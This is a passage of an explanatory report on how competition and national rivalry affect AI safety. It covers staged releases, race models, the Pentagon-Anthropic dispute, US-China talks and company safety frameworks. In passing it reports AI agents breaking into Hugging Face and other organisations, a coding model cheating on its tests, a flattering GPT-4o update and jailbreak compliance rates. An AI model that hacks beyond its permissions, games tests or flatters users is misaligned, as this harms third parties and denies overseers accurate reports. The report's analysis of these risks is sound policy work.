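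### Checking after launch

In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a few users first, watches what happens, and widens access if nothing serious goes wrong. According to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026), Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos before OpenAI did it with Astra. The company loses less revenue by delaying full release this way, because it can begin selling the model while it is still learning about it.

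Real use can supply far more evidence than a test suite. By the 3/*n* rule, 400 test runs without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.75%. If early customers give the model 100,000 tasks and none fails, the limit falls to 0.003%, provided the tasks are independent and the developer would notice every failure. Real tasks also include situations that no evaluator thought of.

Early access to a model with cyber abilities can also help defenders, who can find and repair flaws before attackers have a comparable tool. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that disclosures of software vulnerabilities rose sharply after Anthropic's partners got early access to Claude Mythos Preview, though the timing doesn't prove that Mythos caused the rise.

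Early users may differ from later ones, though. A vetted security company is unlikely to use a model the way a teenager in distress would, or to attack its safeguards like a criminal. Even employees of AI companies may see slightly better behaviour than the public does. Krywko describes an August 2026 study in which the nonprofit Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied the user's identity. The differences were small on average, but models answered more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company.

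The developer also has to measure the right thing. GPT-4o's A/B test was a small staged release, and it made the update look better because it recorded whether people liked the answers. For agents, the developer depends on monitors, and Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that monitoring customers' use of Astra with tools comes at "significant compute cost". OpenAI also warned that the monitors would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, which gives it a commercial reason to make them less sensitive over time.

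When a developer checks after launch, people may also have been harmed before it learns of the problem. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that sampling real interactions doesn't let a developer anticipate new problems. OpenAI needed about two days of monitoring to recognise GPT-4o's sycophancy and another day to restore the old version. That delay may be tolerable for a chatbot that flatters people, if few of them act on its advice. An agent that can break into well-protected systems could do serious damage in much less time, as the agents at Hugging Face did in under 13 hours.

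Staged release is therefore most useful for failures that are frequent, visible and reversible. For rare and severe failures, the developer still needs evidence before any outside user gets access. It would also help to decide in advance how long each stage should last and what result would stop the next one. On the day OpenAI released Astra to selected organisations, it also announced the move to paying users, before the first stage had produced any results.

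## How competition affects developers' safety choices

A developer that delays a release bears most of the losses itself, while rivals that don't delay may gain. Simple models of this situation help us work out how much safety a developer will give up to stay ahead, and when rivals would do better to slow down together.

### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagine several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster.

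A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how much it minds losing. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). It therefore lets the leader win as long as *s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it picks *s* = min(1, Δ/*e*).

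With a lead of 0.2 and *e* = 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. Doubling the lead or halving *e* cuts that chance to 20%. The leader cuts its precautions because the second team could overtake it, even though that never happens. If small gaps in capability explain why the typical leader on Epoch AI's index keeps first place for only about seven weeks, frontier developers have the small leads that make disaster likely in this model.

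Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when teams know less. The table shows what their formulas give when each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2.

| Chance of disaster | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
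| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous in all four rows. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close has a reason to cut safety. Adding teams usually raises the danger too, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than precautions. In that case only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is less likely to beat many rivals.

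### What the model leaves out

The model has a single winner, but AI companies share a market, and a company that loses the lead can regain it with its next release. Falling behind once should therefore do a company less harm, unless the leader makes its early lead permanent by using its AI to speed up its research.

Safety doesn't always slow a developer down. A commenter in *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the paper, argued that an AI would need some kinds of safety to work well in the real world. A coding agent that cheats on its tests, as GPT-5.6 Sol did, is both less safe and less useful. The paper's model also leaves out customers who remember a company's past failures.

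The model can easily include a government regulator, as the same commenter suggested. If the law sets a minimum safety level *m*, the second team can't go below it, so the leader can choose any level up to *m* + Δ without risk of losing. In the example with a lead of 0.2, a minimum of 0.6 raises the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.8. The leader exceeds the legal minimum because it no longer has to worry about a rival that takes almost no precautions.

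### Later models

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. If both race, each firm's profits grow at rate α − β, where α is the gain from its own progress and β is the loss from its rival's. If both keep level with safety research, which moves at a fraction *g* of top speed, profits grow at only *g*(α − β). Keeping to the slower pace therefore pays only if the yearly hazard of disaster from racing is at least (1 − *g*)(α − β).

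Fudenberg and Koh find that firms race when the hazard is low and can sustain a slower pace when it is high. At intermediate levels, either outcome can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. If racing would make profits grow by 10% a year and safety research moves at half of top speed, the firms would keep racing unless the hazard reached about 5% a year. Most people would find a much smaller risk intolerable, but these firms consider only their own lost profits.

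*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a simpler game, in which players choose safe or unsafe development in every round. Under the rules set out in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), unsafe play earns more points each round but adds to the risk of losing everything. Two players who always play safe can expect 59 points each. If one of them instead plays unsafe throughout, that player can expect 121.6 points, but with a probability *p* of losing them all. Safe play by both is therefore stable only if 59 ≥ 121.6(1 − *p*), which requires *p* to be at least about 51.5%. Unsafe play by both remains stable until *p* passes about 92%, because a lone safe player would get only 5.4 points. In the experiment, falling behind drove players towards unsafe choices.

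*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies developing AI, from a system that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable, while safety effort is held fixed. When the companies race, they take 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If they instead follow a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1%. If they still race but each spends 25% of its computing power on safety rather than 5%, the chance falls only to 53.6%.

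The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions that Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan sets the strength of the competition so that the companies choose that speed. If the full-speed risk is below about 11.8%, no strength of competition in the model produces the assumed race. The gap between the two outcomes therefore depends on a very pessimistic starting point, though Gan also finds that competition for the prize accounts for much of the gap when the full-speed risk is 25%.

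More information makes the race more dangerous in the 2013 model, but openness makes it less dangerous in two of the later models. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms find it harder to sustain a slower pace when they can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. These firms keep choosing their speed, so they can respond when a rival pulls ahead, while the 2013 teams choose once and can use information about a close rival only as a reason to cut safety. Gan's companies also choose only once, but they would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published every capability finding immediately, because rivals would get the findings themselves, not just news of who is ahead, and no company could gain a lead. AI companies release models every few weeks and watch each other closely, so repeated choice seems closer to their situation than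 a single choice.

### When safety sells

Competition can favour safety if customers want it and can recognise it. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, expects business and government buyers to be more cautious than consumers (*Who Will Make Money on AI?*, 2026). A bank whose AI agent deletes records suffers the loss itself. Consumers usually can't judge how safe a product is, and some of the harm may fall on other people. In OpenAI's trial of the flattering GPT-4o update, for example, users seemed to like the version that was worse for them. When a company uses a model only internally, there are no customers to demand safety.

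Even when businesses will pay for safety, a developer may not receive the full value of its safety investment. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider that first invests in safety and then bargains over fees with the businesses that use its AI, which also invest in safety themselves. In this model, the provider recovers its spending only through the higher fees it can negotiate, so a provider with little bargaining power has less reason to invest.

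Government buyers can push the other way. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that OpenAI and Google were negotiating to accept a military arrangement that Anthropic had rejected. Employees who signed the letter accused officials of trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in". This is the undercutting that the race model describes, with the customer encouraging it. The employees hoped to weaken the tactic by letting each company's staff know where the others stood.

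Sales figures show little sign that customers punish safety failures. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into three organisations, and its revenue still rose by 47% that quarter. This is weak evidence, because demand for AI was growing quickly for other reasons and some customers may have given Anthropic credit for disclosing the break-ins. But it suggests that a developer can have a breach with little visible damage without losing much business.

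Liability is supposed to cover harm to people who aren't customers, but a company can lose no more than it is worth. Suppose a release has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage and the company is worth $1 trillion. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company's expected loss is at most $1 billion. Insurance could make a developer pay for risk in advance, through higher premiums for riskier products. CNAS wants governments to help an insurance market emerge and to legislate who is liable for what. Insurers would still have few past disasters on which to base premiums for rare ones.

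Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, is more confident in the market. *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026) quotes him as saying that Meta delayed its Muse model "for several months to focus on safety and security" without asking rivals to wait. Nvidia's Jensen Huang also expects market pressure to hold companies accountable, according to *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (ETV Bharat, 2026). In October, *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Meta had caught up with the leaders, so the delay evidently didn't stop it from competing. But Meta was already behind when it waited, and it had income from a large advertising business. A developer that depends on selling the best model would have more to lose from a delay.

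Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks competition for staff can spread good practice, which he calls a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had made them choose Anthropic. He writes that those companies then take more interest in the practice. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi worries that candidates may name a practice just to fit in at Anthropic, and objects that a company that leads to set an example gives its rivals a reason to go faster. Amodei admits this tension. Rivals copy easy commitments more readily than demanding ones, and some safety frameworks let a developer loosen its rules when a competitor moves ahead.

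### Proposals to slow down together

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories ask the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Amodei was among the 1,134 people who signed at launch. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

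Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the letter as a request for the means to slow down if it ever becomes necessary, not a request to slow down now. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the signatories acknowledge that any company that slowed down alone would put itself at a competitive disadvantage.

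In September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further and called for a slowdown now. He argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one at Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet. An extra year or two, he wrote, could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well. He proposed three steps:

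- outside evaluators work inside each company, with access like an employee's;
- companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress;
- democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the plan's first step, allowing evaluators in, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Allowing evaluators in is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than giving up speed, so the quick agreement on that step is little evidence that companies will agree to the other two.

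### Objections to a joint slowdown

A company that slows down needs to know that its rivals have done the same, including in work they do privately before a release. Amodei wants the embedded evaluators to verify this by checking training as well as finished models. The evaluators could report a company that broke an agreement, but someone else would have to make it stop. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", such as a duty for companies to fix the faults testers find.

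Competition law is a bigger obstacle to a coordinated pause than to an agreement on readable reasoning, because rivals would be agreeing to hold back the product itself. In June, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that US antitrust law might prevent such a pause. Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. CNAS recommends that the government spell out when AI companies may work together on safety. However, President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins".

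Critics also suspect the proposal's author of self-interest. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race is dangerous but notes that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. If every company slows by the same amount, the leader stays in front. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* adds that new companies could not afford to comply with heavy regulation. Rules limited to frontier developers would spare most start-ups, but not one about to catch up. The race models don't show whether any gain in safety would justify the loss of competition. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, fewer competitors usually means less danger, but the model leaves out the customers who would pay more, and Gan's common rule also leaves out their losses.

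The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg rejects the need for any pact, arguing that companies can pause on their own and that demand will push them to be safe. This is plausible for faults that customers notice and suffer from, but much less so for a swarm that attacks third parties. In Gan's model, one company's restraint also achieves much less than a rule for all, because its rivals only partly match its slowdown.

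Zuckerberg has also promised to spend most of Meta's computing power on serving users rather than on self-improving AI, and suggests that others do the same. That would limit what drives the race in Gan's model, but the limit would have to be strict. In the model, cutting the share of computing power spent on research from 50% to 25% delays the end of the race by only about four months, because companies keep adding chips.

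Forlini thinks a pact will fail if one party won't comply, and Meta now has models at the frontier. Fudenberg and Koh's results are less bleak. In their slower equilibrium, a firm that is behind races until it catches up, while the leader eventually waits. Meta's race to the frontier is compatible with that, but its behavior now that it has caught up will be a better test, since it could either keep racing or slow down.

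The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September does not set a binding pace of AI development for Meta or anyone else. Gan expects its audits to reduce risk somewhat but not slow the race, because each company would still gain as much from speeding up. By November, Amodei was asking for legislation that includes speed limits, to keep AI from taking over its own development entirely.

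## How national rivalry affects safety rules and practice

The speed limits that Amodei wants would have to come from a government that is itself competing with foreign rivals. A state that wants to keep its companies ahead can make leadership the main aim of its AI policy, use its power as a customer, discourage other authorities from adding rules, or keep what it knows secret. Each puts pressure on developers or makes it harder to check them.

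### The argument about China

The Trump administration argues that strict regulation would give China the lead in AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls Chinese models used in cyberattacks "dangerous" and says the best defence is for American developers to keep their lead (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). President Trump says he is open to "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026).

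How long American developers can delay models for safety work without losing their lead over China depends on the size of that lead. Trump says the United States leads "by a lot". Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. On 30 November, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Amodei said that Anthropic would delay pretraining a new model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards. If every American developer delayed once by six weeks and Chinese developers kept their pace, a seven-month lead would shrink to about five and a half months.

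A lasting slowdown would shrink the American lead more. If the United States leads by *L* months and both countries progress at the same pace until American developers slow to a fraction *r* of it, China catches up after *L*/(1 − *r*) months. A seven-month lead would last 28 months at three-quarters of the old pace and 14 months at half. So the administration has a reasonable objection to a long slowdown that China doesn't join. But the formula overstates the loss if Chinese developers learn partly from American models, because slower progress in the United States would then slow them too.

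Many safety rules don't require anyone to slow down. A company can publish a safety plan or report an incident without delaying a release. The worry about falling behind China is therefore a much stronger argument against a pause than against a duty to disclose.

The administration's chip policy also seems inconsistent with the idea that the United States can't give up any of its lead. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. In November 2026 the department moved to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. Amodei supports three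 bills that would tighten export controls further. Tighter controls could give American developers more time for safety work, though they might just use that time to race one another.

Bessent's point about defence has some support, since disclosures of software flaws rose after Anthropic gave its partners early access to Claude Mythos Preview. But Frudd also quotes him as saying that any AI-based attack "comes from these, the Chinese models", which is wrong. American models broke into Hugging Face and three other organisations during tests in 2026, and staying ahead of China does nothing to contain those models.

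### The dialogue between the two governments

If the US and China followed the same safety rules, neither would fall behind the other by being careful. They also share some of the danger, since an AI agent that escapes from a laboratory in one country can attack computers in the other. Experts see room for the two countries to cooperate on cybersecurity and crisis management, despite mistrust and accusations of AI theft (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

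The US and Chinese governments held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of their trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led it. After Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington later that month, both governments said they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes the two announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House writes "super intelligence" where China writes "AI". Both announcements describe the dialogue as an exchange of views on risks and benefits. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) points out that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

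On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Even without a treaty, knowing how the other's tests worked could help each government judge the other's safety claims. When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, China said in its account of the talks that there would be more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a breakthrough. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University, quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, said the summit would not change America's decision to compete with China. The Taiwanese outlet United Daily News reported that the governments had set the next round for 27 November.

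The incident channel is the most concrete result so far, but public statements don't specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A government also can't pass on a warning it hasn't received. In July, OpenAI took 12 days to discover that its own agents were attacking Hugging Face, so a hotline to Beijing would have carried no warning during the attack. For the channel to work, developers would have to monitor their models closely and tell their governments quickly when something goes wrong.

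### Secrecy about military AI

On 20 November Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision made by AI and not to let AI act autonomously in major military operations. The agreement does not appear in any written statement released after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

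Without definitions, the promise could mean very little, because even an officer with ten seconds to approve a target chosen by a computer is technically involved in the decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless clear limits specify which decisions humans must make. He also said that China's army wants AI to help it decide faster than its opponents.

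Armed forces have good reasons to keep some details of how they use AI secret, because an enemy could exploit a published list of the decisions that need human approval. But secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. If neither side can see how far the other has automated its forces, each may assume the worst and automate more of its own. The competing firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model have the same problem when they can hide new capabilities. Secrecy also makes it hard for independent evaluators to test how a model behaves in a classified operation.

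### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US defence department, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. It argued that current models are not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a human, and that mass surveillance is incompatible with democratic values. The department said it had no plans for either use but objected to a supplier deciding which lawful operations it could carry out.

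Anthropic kept its restrictions and publicly criticised the Department of War's position. On 3 March 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, determined under two laws that the company was a supply chain risk, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). This allowed the department to bar Claude from its contractors' work as well as its own. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the government went further, ordering federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic and telling military contractors that they could not do even unrelated business with the company.

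Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results on largely the same facts:

| | Federal court in California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10, on defence systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the law require a hostile motive? | Yes | No |
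| Why the government acted | To retaliate for public criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Anthropic won a permanent injunction | The department won, two votes to one |

In California, Judge Rita Lin left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude and choose another supplier. But she called the wider campaign against Anthropic "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley (2026) in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*.

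In the D.C. Circuit, the department argued that soldiers could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. According to Steptoe, the department cited an agency where Claude had refused researchers' questions and a possible operation that Anthropic had said would break its terms of use. The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. The majority still considered the risk real because Anthropic trains the model and could in theory send updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The firm adds that Anthropic had already resolved the refusals cited in the case. The department had skipped a procedure the law requires before an exclusion, but the majority considered this harmless. The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent under FASCSA too.

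The department is right to worry about refusals. A model that works in training exercises but refuses an order in combat would endanger the people relying on it, and the department can't fully predict when Claude will refuse. But the department could have protected its operations by using another model. The wider measures Lin blocked did little more to protect those operations, though they made Anthropic's refusal more costly.

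The D.C. ruling could affect other developers. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) says it may let the government use a law traditionally aimed at hostile or compromised suppliers against American companies whose restrictions conflict with its needs. Refusal training, one of the most common safeguards, is such a restriction. A developer that sells to the military now has a reason to build a version that refuses less. Anthropic could afford to resist, and in November it completed the largest initial public offering in history. A smaller company that depended on defence contracts might have had to give in.

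Anthropic has challenged the D.C. ruling, but the FASCSA exclusion was still in force in mid-November, as was the California injunction against the other designation. Contractors have to remove Claude from their defence work only if a contracting officer tells them in writing to do so, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026).

### Washington's campaign against state laws

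The Trump administration has also tried to stop American states from writing their own AI rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also barred states with "onerous" laws from receiving part of the funding from a federal broadband programme, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

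Two months later the White House intervened against HB 286, a bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah. The bill would have applied to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, with the heaviest duties on those earning at least $500 million a year. Those companies would have had to publish a safety plan and report safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Chatbots with a million monthly users would have needed a child protection plan if minors were likely to use them, and whistleblowers would have gained the right to sue.

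On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered it "unfixable". The bill had passed a House committee without a dissenting vote but died in the Senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports. The letter probably contributed to its defeat, though Utah's senators may have had other objections.

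The best argument against state laws is that companies would have to follow many different ones. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue it expects from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends heavily on its assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption.

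Concern about China was a weak reason to oppose HB 286, because the bill applied to only a few very large developers and its main duties would not have delayed a release. The White House may have worried more that other states could copy the bill and add stricter terms. Even that concern did not justify calling the bill "unfixable", since legislators could have amended it to match rules elsewhere.

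The federal campaign has had limited success. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026, though CCIA had asked for a veto. In Congress, a proposal to freeze state AI laws for three years drew opposition from 203 legislators from 42 states, including Fiefia, who in June won a primary for a state Senate seat with 69.5% of the vote. A sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress on frontier developers, is rewriting it so that stricter state laws would stay in force.

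### Europe, Britain and China

The European Union has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. Most of these rules were due to start in August 2026 and will now start on 2 December 2027. Those for AI built into regulated products have moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Commission presented the delay partly as a way to make European companies more competitive. Another reason was that the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late. The EU did not postpone its separate rules for general-purpose models, which matter more for frontier developers.

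Britain's Labour government promised in 2024 to legislate for the most powerful AI models, but its AI update of 7 September 2026 lists no frontier AI bill. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed legislation partly to stay aligned with the Trump administration. If so, American policy affected the rules of an ally that has none of the leading developers. A week after the September update, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.

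China regulates its own developers more than the American argument implies. Rules from 2023 require companies to carry out security assessments and register their algorithms with the authorities if they offer generative AI services to the public that could influence public opinion. A national standard calls for models to refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample of acceptable ones. In July 2026 China added rules for chatbots that act like humans.

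These rules are partly a system of political censorship, and a high refusal rate is weak evidence that an agent would stay within its permissions. The 2023 rules also exempt models that companies don't offer to the public, so they wouldn't cover a swarm that escaped during internal tests. Still, Chinese companies have closed much of the gap with the leading American models while following these rules, which is evidence that a country can impose requirements before release and remain competitive.

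### When rivalry leads to more testing

Fear of foreign attacks can also give a government a reason to examine models more closely. Britain and the United States both announced safety institutes in 2023. In 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and focused it more on crime and national security, while the US Commerce Department turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both governments had become less interested in broad safety rules, but they kept the testers because they wanted to know what the models could do in cyberattacks or weapons development.

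Rivalry also produces information about foreign models. In September 2025 CAISI published tests of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common jailbreak, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models. CAISI is part of the US government, which wants American products to win, so independent evaluators should repeat such comparisons. But customers in any country can use the finding, and the US government had more reason to look for it than DeepSeek did.

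Tests driven by security fears leave gaps. A government worried about hackers has less reason to check whether a chatbot flatters vulnerable users. It may also keep its most important results secret. CAISI's budget is also small for the number of models it has to follow.

The evidence suggests that rivalry has weakened binding rules in the United States while strengthening government testing for threats to national security. The effect on rules is clearest in Utah, where the White House opposed a bill that then failed. The evidence that rivalry has affected the pace of development is much weaker, because American companies would race one another even if China had no AI industry, and nobody can observe how fast they would have moved otherwise. The testing doesn't fully make up for the missing rules, because a government that finds a dangerous ability still needs the power to stop a release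 or the developer's agreement to delay it.

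## Company safety rules and who can stop a release

When no law lets a government stop a release, the decision depends on the developer's own safety framework. The developer writes this framework, decides when it applies and can amend it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, meaning death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also covers only catastrophic risks. An update that makes a model flatter its users, as one did with GPT-4o, therefore falls outside both frameworks.

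### From a test result to a decision

OpenAI starts with automated tests. For each test, it chooses in advance a score that would suggest the model may have reached a capability threshold. The results go to its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, which weighs them alongside other evidence. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for slower work, such as laboratory studies and attacks on the model by human experts.

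In biology, a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it gives someone with basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. OpenAI must then add safeguards before release. It lists the ways the harm could happen and explains what would prevent each one. For misuse, it can argue that users can't get the dangerous help out of the model, that monitors will catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. The advisory group then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI doesn't quantify that standard, so two careful reviewers could read the same report and disagree.

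If a model reaches the higher Critical level, OpenAI's framework requires it to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. In April 2025, OpenAI had not specified them and expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the rewrite was still in progress on 18 August, and two weeks later OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical under the existing framework. It had paused only the work that fell short of new security requirements. OpenAI can argue that those requirements supplied the missing standard, but it wrote them when a major model was nearly ready for release and it had the most to lose from a strict standard.

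OpenAI has since added earlier checks. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. OpenAI also calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, though it regards full safety cases as a long-term aim. The earlier checks matter because a review before release would not have stopped the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI never meant to release the model mainly responsible.

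Anthropic relies more on written argument than on fixed tests. Its policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems in a position to sabotage important work, and one for automated research. A model crosses the research threshold, and counts as "highly capable", if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if automation plausibly doubles the rate of AI progress. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so in Anthropic's example a ninefold yearly gain would have to become 81-fold. The policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, although Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during tests.

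Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, as published in 2025, uses similar thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | April 2025, with a rewrite announced in August 2026 | July 2026 | 2025 |
| Main risks | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, loss of control |
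| What the company has to produce | Reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards | A risk report every three to six months, plus an analysis of any much more capable new model | A safety case before releasing a model that reaches a critical level |
| Who decides | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal governance councils |
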